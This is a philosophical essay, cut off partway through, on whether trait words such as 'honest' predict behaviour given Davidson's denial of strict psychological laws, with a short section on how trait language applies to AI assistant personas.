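# Do trait descriptions predict behaviour when psychology has no strict laws?

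## What are traits, and what would a strict law of behaviour be?

People describe one another with trait words such as "honest", "cautious" and "kind", and use these descriptions to predict what others will do. Employers do this when they hire, and lenders when they decide whom to lend to. Many people now talk about AI systems in the same way. Psychologists measure traits and compare the measurements with behaviour, while philosophers ask what a trait word describes and whether any law connects the trait to behaviour. Nobody has found an exceptionless law connecting honesty, or any other trait, to behaviour. The open questions are how often trait predictions come true in situations nobody has yet observed, and whether their success reflects a real regularity in people or only a convenient vocabulary.

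Suppose a colleague says of Maria, "She's honest, so if payroll refunds her expenses twice, she'll report it." Most people who know Maria would accept this, but it leaves a lot unsaid. Maria has to notice the second payment and believe that it is an error, not a late bonus. She might notice it on the day her father goes into hospital, and forget to report it. The colleague doesn't say how soon Maria would report the money, whether the firm has just cheated her of overtime pay, or how much the payment is, though £15 and £15,000 may not tempt her equally. Her motive is also left open. She might think that the money isn't hers, or she might worry that the auditors will find the error when they come in March.

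### Traits, dispositions and attitudes

A trait is an agent's lasting tendency to act, think or feel in a certain way across a range of situations. Returning one wallet does not make a person honest, and someone who is scrupulous about money but lies freely about where she spent the evening has at most a narrow trait.

A disposition is a property that consists in what its bearer would do under certain conditions. A fragile glass would break if someone struck it, and it is fragile even while nobody touches it. Traits look like dispositions of people, since Maria can be honest throughout a year in which nobody overpays her. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson (2001) wrote that explaining that a sugar cube dissolved in coffee because it was soluble is "not high science", but it isn't empty either. The explanation implies a generalisation about the cube,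 and also that something about the cube causes it to dissolve under the right conditions. Davidson thought that wants and beliefs work similarly, and that the generalisations they imply are about single individuals. If President Ford compromised on an energy bill to curry favour with voters, we learn a lot about Ford from this and almost nothing about people generally. By the same reasoning, "Maria is honest" is already a generalisation, but about Maria alone.

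Davidson was mainly concerned with propositional attitudes, which are mental states whose content can be put into a sentence, such as believing that the refund was a mistake, wanting the firm to have its money back, or intending to email payroll. He left aside pains and tickles, which have no such content. A trait is a longer-lasting tendency in how someone forms such states and acts on them. If Maria is honest, she tends to believe that unexpected money is a mistake, where another person would persuade himself that it is a bonus. She also tends to want to return it, and to act on that desire over her others.

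Davidson did not sharply separate traits from desires. In a 1963 essay he explained an action by pairing a belief with a "pro attitude", roughly anything that inclines a person towards acts of some kind. The term covered both permanent character traits, such as a taste for loud company, and passing fancies that prompt a single act. So his arguments about desires bear on traits too. But trait words can mislead, because people also use them for motives, as when they say a man boasts from vanity. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had analysed this as a lawlike claim that the man does whatever he thinks will win admiration and envy, whenever he finds the chance. Critics objected that a man may boast from vanity just once. Davidson replied that even then the man wanted admiration and believed that boasting would bring it. That explains the boast, but predicting another one requires that the vanity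 last.

### Strict laws and looser generalisations

The prediction about Maria relies on a generalisation such as "honest people report errors in their own favour". What kind of generalisation could it be?

A strict law names everything that could prevent its outcome, so no outside factor can explain a failure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, such a law states that, given certain standing conditions, an event of one kind is followed by an event of another kind. For Maria, those conditions would have to cover the noticing, the hospital, the overtime and everything else that might interfere, in a finite list. Davidson argued that no strict law can use psychological terms and that only physics might have such laws. Even in physics, according to the entry, no one seems to know a true strict law that predicts anything.

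The nearest thing to an example is probably radioactive decay, which also shows why a strict law may be probabilistic. An isolated atom of carbon-14 has an even chance of decaying within about 5,700 years. If one atom decays this afternoon and its neighbour lasts another ten thousand years, then on the standard understanding of quantum mechanics, no further fact explains the difference. The law is therefore complete even though it gives only probabilities, and completeness is what makes a law strict. In his 1970 paper *Mental Events*, Davidson allowed that the final theory of physics might be probabilistic in this way, in which case "there will be no better to be had".

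The generalisation "honest people report such errors nine times in ten" is also probabilistic, but when Maria fails to report one, her colleagues can ask why, and they will often find an answer, such as that her father was in hospital. Putting a number on a generalisation does not make it strict. Usage varies, however. The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Are There Psychophysical Laws?*, reserves "strict" for laws whose outcome always occurs, so he counts every merely probabilistic generalisation as non-strict.

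A hedged generalisation holds "other things being equal" (*ceteris paribus*), and its exceptions cannot be fully listed in its own terms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example "Whenever it rains, the grass gets wet", which fails if someone has pitched a tent on the lawn. A meteorologist could keep adding conditions about wind, temperature and drop size without ever covering this exception, because tents are not part of meteorology. Psychological generalisations have similar exceptions, since a bodily injury can always prevent a person from doing what their beliefs and wants would otherwise lead them to do. Maria, for example, may have a stroke before she finishes writing the email. Davidson accepted hedged generalisations in psychology, and in *Mental Events* he described everyday practical wisdom as made up of claims that people take to be only roughly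 true, state as probabilities, or protect with generous escape clauses. Whether a claim with an open-ended escape clause has any definite content is a separate dispute.

A statistical regularity is a weaker claim still, about how often or how closely two things go together in some population. For instance, taller American adults tend to be heavier. A tall, light man is not an exception that has to be explained away, as the dry grass under the tent is. Diet, build and age would also help to explain his weight, whereas nothing beyond the half-life of carbon-14 helps to explain when an atom of it decays. The regularity might also be weaker in another country. If "honest people report errors" is a regularity of this kind, it means that a larger share of people who score high on honesty report errors than of people who score low, and it could be true even if their honesty played no part in their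 doing so.

### Accuracy, causes and what makes a description true

That last possibility is a reason to separate three questions about a trait description: whether it predicts behaviour, whether it cites a cause, and what in the agent makes it true.

One thing can predict another without causing it. A falling barometer reading often predicts a storm quite well, but a drop in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. The label "honest" might predict behaviour in the same way. Perhaps people are called honest because they are well paid and closely supervised, and the pay and supervision also lead them to report their errors.

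A mental state can also cause an act and yet, taken alone, be a poor predictor of it. In an essay first published in 1976, Davidson guessed at how often people do the things they have some reason to do, and called the frequency "vanishingly small". As an illustration, he suggested comparing the number of actual adulteries with the number that people commit in their hearts. Yet he held that when someone does act on a desire, the desire is a cause of the act.

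What makes the description true is a separate question. For sugar, chemists can answer it by describing the crystal and how water pulls it apart. For Maria, the possible answers include a settled concern for fairness, a fear of auditors, and a habit she picked up from a strict first boss. Different things might also account for her behaviour on different occasions, in which case "honest" is just a label for them all. Davidson pointed out in 1963 that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without doing it for that reason. Maria may both care about fairness and fear the auditors, and either would make sense of her email to payroll.

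This distinction matters even to someone who only wants good forecasts. Suppose Maria has reported ten errors, all of which an audit would have caught. Her record supports a prediction that she will report an eleventh error of the same sort, whatever her motives. It helps much less with an error that no audit could find, because concern for fairness would lead her to report it, while fear of auditors would give her no reason to. Accurate predictions in familiar cases are therefore weak evidence about what causes the behaviour, and unfamiliar cases are often the ones in which people most want help from a trait word.

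### Reading a correlation

Psychologists usually express predictive accuracy as a correlation coefficient, written *r*. It measures how closely two quantities vary together across a group, from −1 (one falls exactly as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (one rises exactly as the other does). The number means little to most people at first sight. In *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect* (1982), the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and his co-author Donald Rubin proposed converting it into success rates.

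Suppose that 200 employees each receive a double refund. A questionnaire divides them into a more honest 100 and a less honest 100, and exactly half of the 200 report the error. If the questionnaire were useless, 50 in each group would report it. Otherwise the rates, in per cent, are 50 + 100*r*/2 for the more honest group and 50 − 100*r*/2 for the other:

| Correlation | More honest group who report | Less honest group who report |
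|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.20 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.40 | 70% | 30% |

Someone who predicts that the more honest employees will report and the others won't is right 60 per cent of the time at *r* = 0.20 and 70 per cent at *r* = 0.40, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

The conversion is a simplification. Randolph and Edmondson (2005) stress in *Using the Binomial Effect Size Display* that the even split is artificial and that readers may mistake the percentages for real data. The actual split can matter a lot. If nine employees in ten report double refunds, a correlation of 0.20 means that about 96 per cent of the more honest half report them, against 84 per cent of the rest. If everybody reports them, honesty scores cannot correlate with reporting at all, even though the prediction "Maria will report it" is always correct. A correlation measures how well a trait score tells people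 apart, not how often a prediction about one person succeeds.

Real questionnaires give graded scores, and cutting those into two halves throws information away. In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, Funder and Ozer (2019) give a correction for cases where both measures are graded and each is cut at its midpoint. The corrected formula divides by three instead of two, which lowers the hit rates to about 57 and 63 per cent.

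Funder and Ozer list some familiar correlations for comparison. Height and weight among American adults correlate at 0.44, and being male correlates with being heavier at 0.26. The effect of drugs such as ibuprofen on pain is about 0.14. They also warn against the common habit of squaring *r* and saying that a correlation of 0.40 "explains only 16 per cent of the variance". In their counterexample, a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps any coin that lands heads. The payout correlates at 0.45 with the nickel and 0.89 with the dime, a ratio of one to two, which matches the coins' values. Squaring the correlations gives 20 and 80 per cent, as though the dime mattered four times as much.

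### How a language model becomes an assistant

People now also apply trait words to AI assistants, where it is less obvious what the words describe. A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In pre-training, developers train it on a huge body of books, web pages, computer code and conversations, and it learns to continue a text as many different people and fictional characters would. The developers then format a text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and have the model write the Assistant's turns. In post-training, they adjust the network further, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones. The Assistant persona is the character whose replies this training shapes. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) distinguish this persona from the network much as one would distinguish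 a character in a story from the story's author. They regard the character's traits as a key determiner of the assistant's behaviour, but are unsure how complete an account of that behaviour this gives. Developers have aimed at traits from early on. According to the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, the first assistant paper from the AI company Anthropic, in 2021, set "helpful, honest, and harmless" as the target. Calling such a system honest may therefore describe the persona, the network that produces it, or both.

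## Why did Davidson deny that there are strict psychological laws?

Davidson's view that psychology has no strict laws came out of a puzzle about causes. When Maria decides to tell payroll about the second refund, her decision seems to make her fingers move across the keyboard. Davidson believed that a strict law covers every cause and its effect, but also that no strict law concerns decisions. In *Mental Events* he tried to show how all three claims could be true.

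### Three principles that seem to conflict

According to the interaction principle, at least some mental events cause physical events or are caused by them. Davidson's example was the sinking of the battleship *Bismarck*, which perceptions, calculations and decisions helped cause. In perception, a physical event causes a mental one, as when a ship's approach causes a lookout to believe that a ship is approaching.

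In 1970 Davidson assumed, without arguing for it, that wherever one event causes another, a strict law covers the two (the cause-law principle). He also held that there are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events (the anomalism principle, where "anomalous" means "falling under no law").

These three principles seem inconsistent. If Maria's decision made her fingers move, some strict law has to cover the decision and the movement. One would expect that law to be "whenever a person makes a decision of this kind, in these conditions, their fingers move in this way", but the anomalism principle excludes such laws.

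Davidson resolves this problem by distinguishing causes from laws. Causation holds between particular events, however anyone describes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an explosion that brings down a bridge. If the explosion was also the most newsworthy event of the day, then the most newsworthy event of the day brought down the bridge. That statement is true, but it doesn't explain the collapse, and engineering has no law about newsworthy events. Explanations and laws depend on how people describe events. So a strict law may cover Maria's decision under a description that doesn't call it a decision.

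Maria's decision caused her fingers to move, so a strict law covers the two events under some description. The anomalism principle implies that this law cannot describe the decision in mental terms. Davidson thought that only physics could supply such a law, so the decision must also have a physical description, which for him made it a physical event. Anomalous monism therefore holds that each mental event that causes or results from a physical event is itself physical, although no strict laws connect mental with physical descriptions.

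Most earlier philosophers who identified mental events with brain events expected the evidence to come from correlations. They thought that pain could be a certain brain process only if the two always occurred together. Davidson identified individual mental events with individual physical events, so he needed no such correlation. Maria's decision on Tuesday and a decision with the same content a month later may be different patterns of activity in her brain. Davidson added that the mental supervenes on the physical, meaning that two events alike in every physical respect must be alike in every mental respect. He thought that this dependence, too, could hold without strict laws linking mental and physical kinds. Many critics have replied that on this view an event's mental properties make no difference to what it causes.

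At a conference in 1971, Robin Attfield objected that if mental events are physical events, then the laws Davidson denied must exist after all. If a physical law connects a change in Attfield's brain with its cause, and that change is his seeing a fly, then a law must also connect his seeing the fly with its cause. Davidson denied that this follows, because a law connects events only under certain descriptions. Suppose it is a law that water boils when heated to a certain temperature, and that the boiling of a kettle this morning was the event that woke Maria. There is still no law connecting the heating of water with events that wake Maria.

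Davidson therefore held that even someone who knew the entire physical history of the world might be unable to predict a single mental event under its mental description. In *The Material Mind* (1973), he imagined that scientists had built an artificial man, Art, who was physically indistinguishable from any other man. Art's makers could explain each of his movements in physical terms, but they might still be unable to identify any particular mechanism as his belief that it is raining. Davidson argued that they would learn much less about psychology from him than one might expect.

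### Does every cause need a strict law?

The argument for identity depends on the cause-law principle, which several philosophers have rejected. Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that we often know one thing caused another without believing any matching generalisation. We can be sure that striking this match lit it, while knowing that plenty of struck matches don't light. Davidson could agree, because the law he needed might describe the match in terms nobody at the scene has thought of. But nobody seems able to produce such a law, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists appear to have managed well without any.

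A strict law, in Davidson's sense, may be probabilistic, like the law of radioactive decay. This answers another objection, based on quantum physics, which the encyclopedia associates with Nancy Cartwright. The objection is that if particles behave indeterministically, there seem to be causes without strict laws.

John McDowell's objection draws more on Davidson's own philosophy. Elsewhere Davidson had attacked the idea that the senses deliver raw data that the mind then organises with concepts. McDowell suspects that the cause-law principle is a remnant of that idea. David Hume held that we only observe one event and then another, so we need a regularity before we can call the first a cause. McDowell thinks that someone who gives up the idea of raw data has no reason left to demand the regularity.

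In 1995 Davidson offered a defence of the cause-law principle. Causes produce changes, and he argued that only the predicates that figure in laws pick out real changes. Doctors once described illness as a shift in the balance of the four humours, but there are no laws about humours, and so no such shifts. Even if this is right, it shows only that causes need laws of some kind, and hedged laws might be enough. The principle therefore remains an assumption, though many people find it a natural one. Davidson needs it to prove that mental events are physical, but his case against strict psychological laws, which is the part that bears on trait words, does not rely on it.

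### Physical events can always intrude

Davidson argued that the mental is not a closed system, because much of what affects it is not itself mental. A law stated wholly in mental terms can therefore have exceptions. One such law might be "anyone who believes that a payment is an error, and wants above all to return it, will decide to return it", but Maria may have that belief and desire and faint before she decides. In ordinary perception, too, light and sound give people beliefs that nobody could have predicted from their earlier thoughts.

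Davidson also distinguished two ways of improving a rough generalisation. If a dropped ball falls more slowly than physicists predicted, they can allow for air resistance, which is another physical quantity. He called a generalisation "homonomic" if people can sharpen it like this, within its own vocabulary. He called it "heteronomic" if they have to change vocabulary, as Maria's colleagues would if they added conditions about the blood supply to her brain. He supposed that most practical knowledge, and most science, was heteronomic.

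This argument is persuasive, but it isn't specific to psychology, because geology and meteorology aren't closed systems either. Someone could also try to make a psychological law strict by adding physical conditions to it, such as no fainting and a normal blood supply. The result would be a psychophysical law, one that mixes mental and physical terms, and Davidson needed a separate argument to rule out strict laws of that kind.

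### Attitudes answer to a standard of rationality

Davidson led up to that argument by discussing the failed attempt to define mental states in terms of behaviour. Suppose we say that a man believes there is life on Mars if he produces the sound "Yes" when he hears the sound "Is there life on Mars?" His response shows what he believes only if he understands English, took the sound as a question and meant to answer it. Each condition we add to repair the definition brings in another mental term. Davidson admitted that such failures give at best a hint that there are no psychophysical laws, because a determined opponent could always offer a longer definition and ask for a counterexample.

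Laws that lead from reasons to actions face a similar problem. In *Psychology as Philosophy* (1974), Davidson considered the truism that a man who wants to eat an acorn omelette generally will, if he has the opportunity and no other desire overrides. A physicist can check for a vacuum before dropping a weight, and correct for any air, but nobody can check in the same way, before the man acts, that no other desire will override. The right desire and belief can also cause the right movement without the person acting intentionally. In an example of Davidson's that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, a climber realises that he would be safer without the weight of the man on his rope, and the thought so unnerves him that he loosens his grip and drops the man unintentionally. A law about intentional action would have to specify how reasons must cause a movement, and Davidson doubted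 that anyone could do this without using further mental terms.

Davidson's central argument starts from an analogy with measurement. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. If someone's measurements of three rods broke this rule, she would conclude that a rod had stretched or that her test was a bad one. She would be very slow to give up the rule itself, because without it she couldn't assign lengths to anything. He thought that consistency and rationality play a similar role for attitudes. If a man seems to prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, all at once, it is unclear what he prefers, or whether "prefers" is the right word.

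This is the basis of the principle of charity, under which an interpreter looks for a reading that makes the other person mostly consistent, mostly right and mostly in pursuit of sensible things, by the interpreter's own standards. Davidson meant this as a requirement of interpretation rather than a kindness, because an interpreter has to work out what people believe, what they want and what their words mean all at once, from the same behaviour. If people could be wrong about nearly everything, countless combinations of strange beliefs, desires and meanings would fit whatever they did, and the interpreter could not choose between them.

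Suppose that on Monday a colleague hears Maria say of the second refund, "I'm leaving it where it is," and concludes that she wants to keep the money. On Thursday he learns that payroll has asked staff not to send duplicates back, because the bank will reverse them, and that Maria has been careful to keep enough in her account to cover the reversal. He now thinks that she wanted the firm to have its money all along, and that her remark meant she would not interfere. Nothing has changed about the sounds she made on Monday or what happened in her brain. He prefers the new reading because it makes better sense of her as a reasonable person.

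Physicists also revise old readings, for instance when they discover that a thermometer was faulty. Davidson thought attitudes were special because we revise our attributions of them to make the best sense of what a person says and does. Suppose a neuroscientist announces a strict law that anyone in brain state B wants to keep the money, and Maria was in state B on Monday. By Thursday, everything she has said and done makes most sense if on Monday she wanted to return it. If the neuroscientist insists on the law, he is no longer using "wants" for what makes sense of people's actions and is, in Davidson's phrase, changing the subject. If he accepts the evidence about Maria's reasons, his law has an exception and so isn't strict.

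The weak point is the assumption that someone could be in state B even if their words and actions, fully understood, didn't show that they want to keep the money. Perhaps state B never occurs in such people. According to the entry on anomalous monism in *The Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Mind*, several critics have made a similar reply to Davidson's defenders, arguing that, for all anyone knows, psychophysical laws might preserve the rational connections between attitudes. Davidson conceded that nothing he could say on the matter amounted to a proof. He allowed that a true, exceptionless generalisation linking the mental and the physical might exist, but claimed that we would never have reason to believe it more than roughly true.

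Irrational people do not by themselves disprove Davidson's claim that rationality is essential to psychological explanation. John Campbell (2020) argues that Davidson must give up this claim because beliefs can cause other mental states to which they bear no rational relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism*, this argument overlooks how we come to know what an irrational person believes. We can say that a man irrationally believes his neighbour is poisoning him only if most of what he thinks about neighbours and poison makes sense.

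### Davidson's experiments on choice

Davidson had tested ideas about rationality in the laboratory before he wrote about them as a philosopher. In the 1950s he and Patrick Suppes studied how people choose between gambles. A choice depends both on how much someone values the prizes and on how likely she thinks they are, so it is hard to see how an experimenter could learn either from choices alone. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had found a way in the 1920s. Offer a woman two gambles: $1,000 if it rains and a kick if it doesn't, or a kick if it rains and $1,000 if it doesn't. Write *p* for the probability she gives to rain and *u* for the value she puts on an outcome. If she doesn't mind which gamble she gets, then

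*p* · *u*($1,000) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(kick) = *p* · *u*(kick) + (1 − *p*) · *u*($1,000).

Since she prefers the money to the kick, this can hold only if *p* is one half. The experimenter can now use rain as a fair coin to measure how much she values other things, and then use those values to measure how likely she thinks other events are. The method assumes that she chooses whatever has the highest expected value, and that her preferences are consistent and don't change during the experiment.

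Davidson and Merrill Carlsmith found that people's choices changed with repeated testing. They had people choose between every pair in a small set of options, and repeat this over several sessions. The options were too complicated for anyone to remember earlier choices, and nobody was paid until the end. At first people often chose in circles, taking *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*. The circles gradually disappeared, and after six sessions everyone was close to perfectly consistent, despite having had no feedback. Even more surprisingly, when the experimenters treated each person's most frequent choice in a pair as the real preference, they found almost no circles over the whole experiment. Davidson could not find a theory to explain this, and gave up experimental psychology.

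Davidson later drew the philosophical moral that it is very easy to read choices as consistent and to treat the exceptions as slips. In *Hempel on Explaining Action* (1976) he supported this with a result from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Almost all their subjects preferred a certain $400 to an even chance of $1,000, and almost all preferred a one-in-ten chance of $1,000 to a one-in-five chance of $400. If getting nothing has a value of zero, these preferences seem inconsistent, because the first means that $400 is worth more than half as much as $1,000 and the second means that it is worth less than half. But Tversky pointed out that getting nothing after turning down a certain $400 may be worse than just getting nothing. If the experimenter counts these as two different outcomes, the contradiction disappears. Davidson concluded that such experiments can be taken as tests of whether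 people are rational, but that it is at least as plausible to take them as tests of whether the experimenter has found out what people prefer.

Lee (2010), in *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology*, questions this conclusion. Lee points out that in the 1950s Davidson and Suppes treated their assumptions about rationality as simplifications that the data might overturn. Davidson declared assumptions of this kind indispensable only after the model failed. Kahneman and Tversky later did without some of them. They assumed that people believed the odds they were told, and found that preferences reverse when the same gamble is worded differently. Lee also cites later experiments in which people's preferences are circular. Psychologists can evidently attribute preferences to people who break one axiom or another, so no single axiom looks indispensable.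 Davidson can fall back on the claim that people must be mostly rational, which these findings don't contradict. But that requirement is much looser than the rule for length, so it is less clear why it should rule out laws.

Suppes, a former collaborator of Davidson's, also objects in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science* that Davidson separates psychology from physics more than is warranted. He quotes a historian of mechanics on how little experiment has influenced that subject. If the historian is right, psychology is not the only science whose practitioners protect some principles from conflicting data.

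### Attempts to complete the argument

Several philosophers have tried to explain why a standard of rationality should exclude psychophysical laws. Jaegwon Kim (1985) starts by supposing that such laws exist. For example, brain state P1 might be strictly correlated with believing that a payment is a mistake and that mistaken payments should be returned, and brain state P2 with believing that this payment should be returned. Kim takes it to be a necessary truth that anyone with the first two beliefs has the third, since otherwise we would not credit them with the first two. Replacing the beliefs with the correlated brain states gives a physical law that P1 leads to P2. But physical laws could have been otherwise. This law would explain why people draw an elementary inference, so the apparently necessary truth about reasoning could have been otherwise too. Kim concludes that we should reject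 the psychophysical laws.

Kim's principle about inference is a strict law in mental terms, and Davidson accepted no such laws. One could avoid the difficulty by rejecting the principle and keeping the psychophysical laws. Kim replies that the principle is a norm for how people should reason, but he also uses it to predict which beliefs they will have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hedged version of the argument as promising, though it is doubtful whether one may substitute brain states for beliefs within a claim about necessity.

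McDowell (1985) argues that the obstacle to strict psychological laws lies in our grasp of rationality. When we finally understand someone who puzzled us, we sometimes discover that our idea of what is reasonable was too narrow. McDowell infers that nobody could write down, once and for all, what rationality requires. But in many such cases, a simpler explanation is that we have learned something new about the other person, as Maria's colleague did. And even if nobody can codify what people ought to think, someone might still be able to codify what they will think, because people do not always think as they ought.

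William Child looks instead at the generalisations we use in daily life. They are rules of thumb, and applying one to a particular case requires knowing a great deal about its context. People also have no fixed set of aims that a law could mention. But a complete list of the conditions a struck match needs to light would be enormous too, and a law could in principle mention whatever aims a person has at the time. Child gives no reason why physicists could complete such a list and psychologists could not.

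Davidson later suggested a different reason why there are no strict psychological laws. We define many concepts partly by causes and effects; a burn counts as sunburn, for example, only if the sun caused it. He held that mental concepts are of this kind, and that such concepts don't appear in strict laws because they pick out only some of the factors that contribute to an event, the ones that interest us. He never properly argued for this general claim about causal concepts. If it is true, it applies to biology and geology as much as to psychology, and it doesn't depend on rationality.

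None of these arguments is conclusive. The case against purely psychological laws is strong because physical events can interrupt any train of thought, while the case against psychophysical laws is plausible but unproved.

### What the argument leaves standing

When listeners in 1971 took Davidson to be attacking psychology, he quickly denied it. He guessed that geologists and meteorologists are in practice far less precise than many psychologists who study perception. But he argued that psychologists cannot get rid of the remaining imprecision while they go on using words like "believes" and "wants". If a mental event of one sort has usually accompanied a physical event of another, that is often a good reason to expect the same next time. Commentators disagree about whether the generalisations that support such expectations are laws. Jerry Fodor and others take them to be laws with exceptions,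 like those of other sciences, while Kim, McDowell and Child regard them as norms of reasoning rather than laws. On either reading, Davidson accepted hedged generalisations, so he was not saying that people are unpredictable. Honest people might report overpayments 999 times in 1,000 without any strict law connecting honesty with reporting.

The philosopher Carl Hempel had argued that explaining an action by its reasons relies on a general law about what rational agents do, together with the claim that this agent was rational. Hempel treated rationality as a character trait, which some people have and others lack. Davidson replied that people without the trait also act for reasons, and that "the looniest action has its reason". He thought that a prediction, as in the case of President Ford, is supported by knowledge of what the particular person wants and believes. We use general knowledge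 about people to judge how long such states are likely to last and what changes them.

Davidson limited his argument to concepts that are logically tied to propositional attitudes, and the trait of honesty is one of these, since nobody can lie without believing that what they say is false. The colleague who misread Maria's wishes on Monday would have misjudged her honesty for the same reason. So the argument is as strong for honesty, kindness and caution as it is for wanting and believing. It is weaker for traits that involve little interpretation, such as being energetic or easily startled. There are probably no strict laws about those either, but only because illness or injury can interfere with them, as it can with anything people do.

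## Do mental descriptions cite causes or only accompany them?

On Davidson's theory, Maria's decision to report the second refund can cause her email to payroll because the decision is a physical event. But the decision causes her fingers to move only if a strict law covers both events, and strict laws are stated in purely physical terms, so the law leaves out the fact that this was a decision to report an overpayment. Many philosophers have concluded that, if Davidson is right, this fact makes no difference to what her fingers do. Her colleagues may explain the email by her decision or her honesty, but on this view they would be citing something that was merely present, while only the physical features of the event affected what happened.

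Fred Dretske gives the example of a soprano whose pleas shatter a glass. Suppose she sings "forgive" on a high note and the glass breaks. Her singing is a single event that is high and loud and also has a meaning. If she had sung "tomato" at the same pitch and volume, the glass would still have broken, but if she had sung "forgive" an octave lower, it wouldn't have. So the meaning of what she sang didn't cause the glass to break, even though the event that broke it had a meaning.

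Different features of one event can also matter to different parts of its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* gives the example of a square paperweight that falls into soft clay. Its shape accounts for the shape of the dent and its mass for the depth, while its colour accounts for neither.

The critics compare the content of Maria's decision to the meaning of the soprano's word, and the physical features of Maria's brain to the pitch. The comparison is imperfect because a soprano can change the word and keep the pitch, but Davidson held that the mental supervenes on the physical, so Maria's decision could not differ in content from another event that was physically just like it. Much of the dispute is about whether this dependence is enough to answer the critics.

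### Kim's charge and McLaughlin's distinction

Jaegwon Kim, who had earlier tried to complete Davidson's argument against psychophysical laws, became the best-known critic of the theory built on it. In *The Myth of Nonreductive Materialism* (1989), he argued that if events are causes only as instances of physical laws, mental properties could be redistributed among events at random, or removed altogether, without changing any causal relation. On this account, if Maria's decision had been a wish for lunch instead, she would still have typed the same email. Kim answered the objection that a wish for lunch would have required a different brain event by saying that it assumes a dependable link between mental and physical properties, which Davidson denied. He thought that a materialist must either reduce mental properties to physical ones or stop treating them as real, since there is little reason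 to count a property as real if it has no effects.

Brian McLaughlin made the charge more precise by distinguishing two kinds of epiphenomenalism. Token epiphenomenalism is the view that mental events have no effects, which Davidson rejects. Type epiphenomenalism is the view that mental events have effects, but never because of their mental properties.

McLaughlin also found a gap in the critics' reasoning, as Julie Yoo explains in *The Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Mind*. Even if an event has its effects in virtue of its physical properties, it doesn't follow that it has them *only* in virtue of those. According to a summary of her 1993 article on the online bibliography PhilPapers, Renée Bilodeau argues that the critics assume a property can matter only if it appears in a law, whereas Davidson said only that some strict law covers each cause and its effect. So his principles do not contradict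 the claim that mental properties matter, though he still needed to explain how they could.

### Davidson's answer in "Thinking Causes"

In *Thinking Causes* (1993), Davidson argued that it makes no sense to ask whether Maria's decision moved her fingers in virtue of its mental properties or its physical ones. He held that events cause other events however anyone describes them, and that the phrase "in virtue of" applies to explanations rather than to causation.

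Kim, in *Can Supervenience and "Non-strict Laws" Save Anomalous Monism?* (1993), and McLaughlin both replied that they could agree that causation relates events. McLaughlin distinguished two claims. The first, which Davidson had reason to resist, is that the *fact* that an event has a certain property causes another fact. The second is that one event causes another, and something about the two events explains why. *Mental Causation*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, illustrates the second claim with weight. If Maria weighs less than her brother, this is true however we describe them, but something about each of them, their mass, still explains why it is true.

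Árnadóttir and Crane, in *There is no Exclusion Problem*, side with Davidson and think his critics misunderstood his theory of events. But his answer seems only to move the difficulty. Davidson can say that the singing broke the glass without mentioning properties, yet he still has to say why the pitch helps to explain the breakage and the word sung doesn't, and whether the content of Maria's decision is more like the pitch or the word.

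Davidson offered supervenience as part of the answer. If two events differ mentally, they must also differ physically, and physical differences affect what events cause. He concluded that mental differences therefore matter to what events cause too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this gets the dependence backwards, because the physical difference is supposed to account for the mental one.

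Supervenience can't be enough to make a property causally relevant, as the soprano example shows. Suppose the beauty of a note depends entirely on its acoustic properties, so that two notes can't differ in beauty without differing in sound. Differences in sound affect whether glasses break. By Davidson's reasoning, beauty therefore makes a difference to whether glasses break, yet nobody would say that a glass broke because the note was beautiful.

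### Counterfactuals and hedged laws

Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer (1987) tried to do without strict laws. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* sets out their account, a mental property of a cause is relevant to a physical property of its effect if four conditions hold:

1. The first event causes the second.
2. The first event has the mental property and the second has the physical one.
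3. If the first event had lacked the mental property, the second would have lacked the physical one.
4. The two properties are independent, so that neither guarantees the other as a matter of logic or metaphysics.

Maria's decision seems to pass this test. It caused her fingers to move, and if it had not been a decision to report the refund, they would not have typed those words.

The usual objection is that the third condition is too easy to meet. A fire melts a piece of wax by its heat and also gives off smoke. If there had been no smoke, there would probably have been no fire, and the wax would have stayed solid. So the melting seems to depend on the smoke, even though the smoke did nothing to the wax. A defender could reply that if someone blew the smoke away while the fire kept burning, the wax would still melt. But we can't test Maria's decision in the same way, because supervenience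 rules out removing its content while leaving her brain as it was.

Jerry Fodor wrote in *Making Mind Matter More* (1989) that if his wanting something is never responsible for his reaching for it, then "it's the end of the world". He argued that a property is causally relevant if it appears in a causal law, even a hedged one that allows exceptions, and that a mental property in such a law is enough to bring about its effect when nothing interferes. Geology gives this view some support. Fast rivers erode their banks, other things being equal, and nobody infers from the exceptions that a river's speed is irrelevant to erosion.

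Critics reply that "other things being equal" may leave a law without content, or that norms of rationality govern mental properties, which therefore don't belong in laws of any kind. Brian Garrett (1999, also summarised on PhilPapers) argues that Davidson can't both use Fodor's solution and keep his own argument for monism, which depends on every cause falling under a strict law. If the hedged law "people who decide to report an error usually do so" were enough to make Maria's decision a cause, Davidson could no longer infer that the decision has a physical description. He could answer that causation requires a strict law, while a hedged law is enough to make a property causally relevant. This is consistent, but he would have to explain why the two standards differ.

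### The exclusion argument

Kim had another argument, which doesn't depend on any view about laws. Árnadóttir and Crane set it out as follows:

1. Some mental causes have physical effects.
2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
3. Mental and physical causes do not overdetermine their effects.
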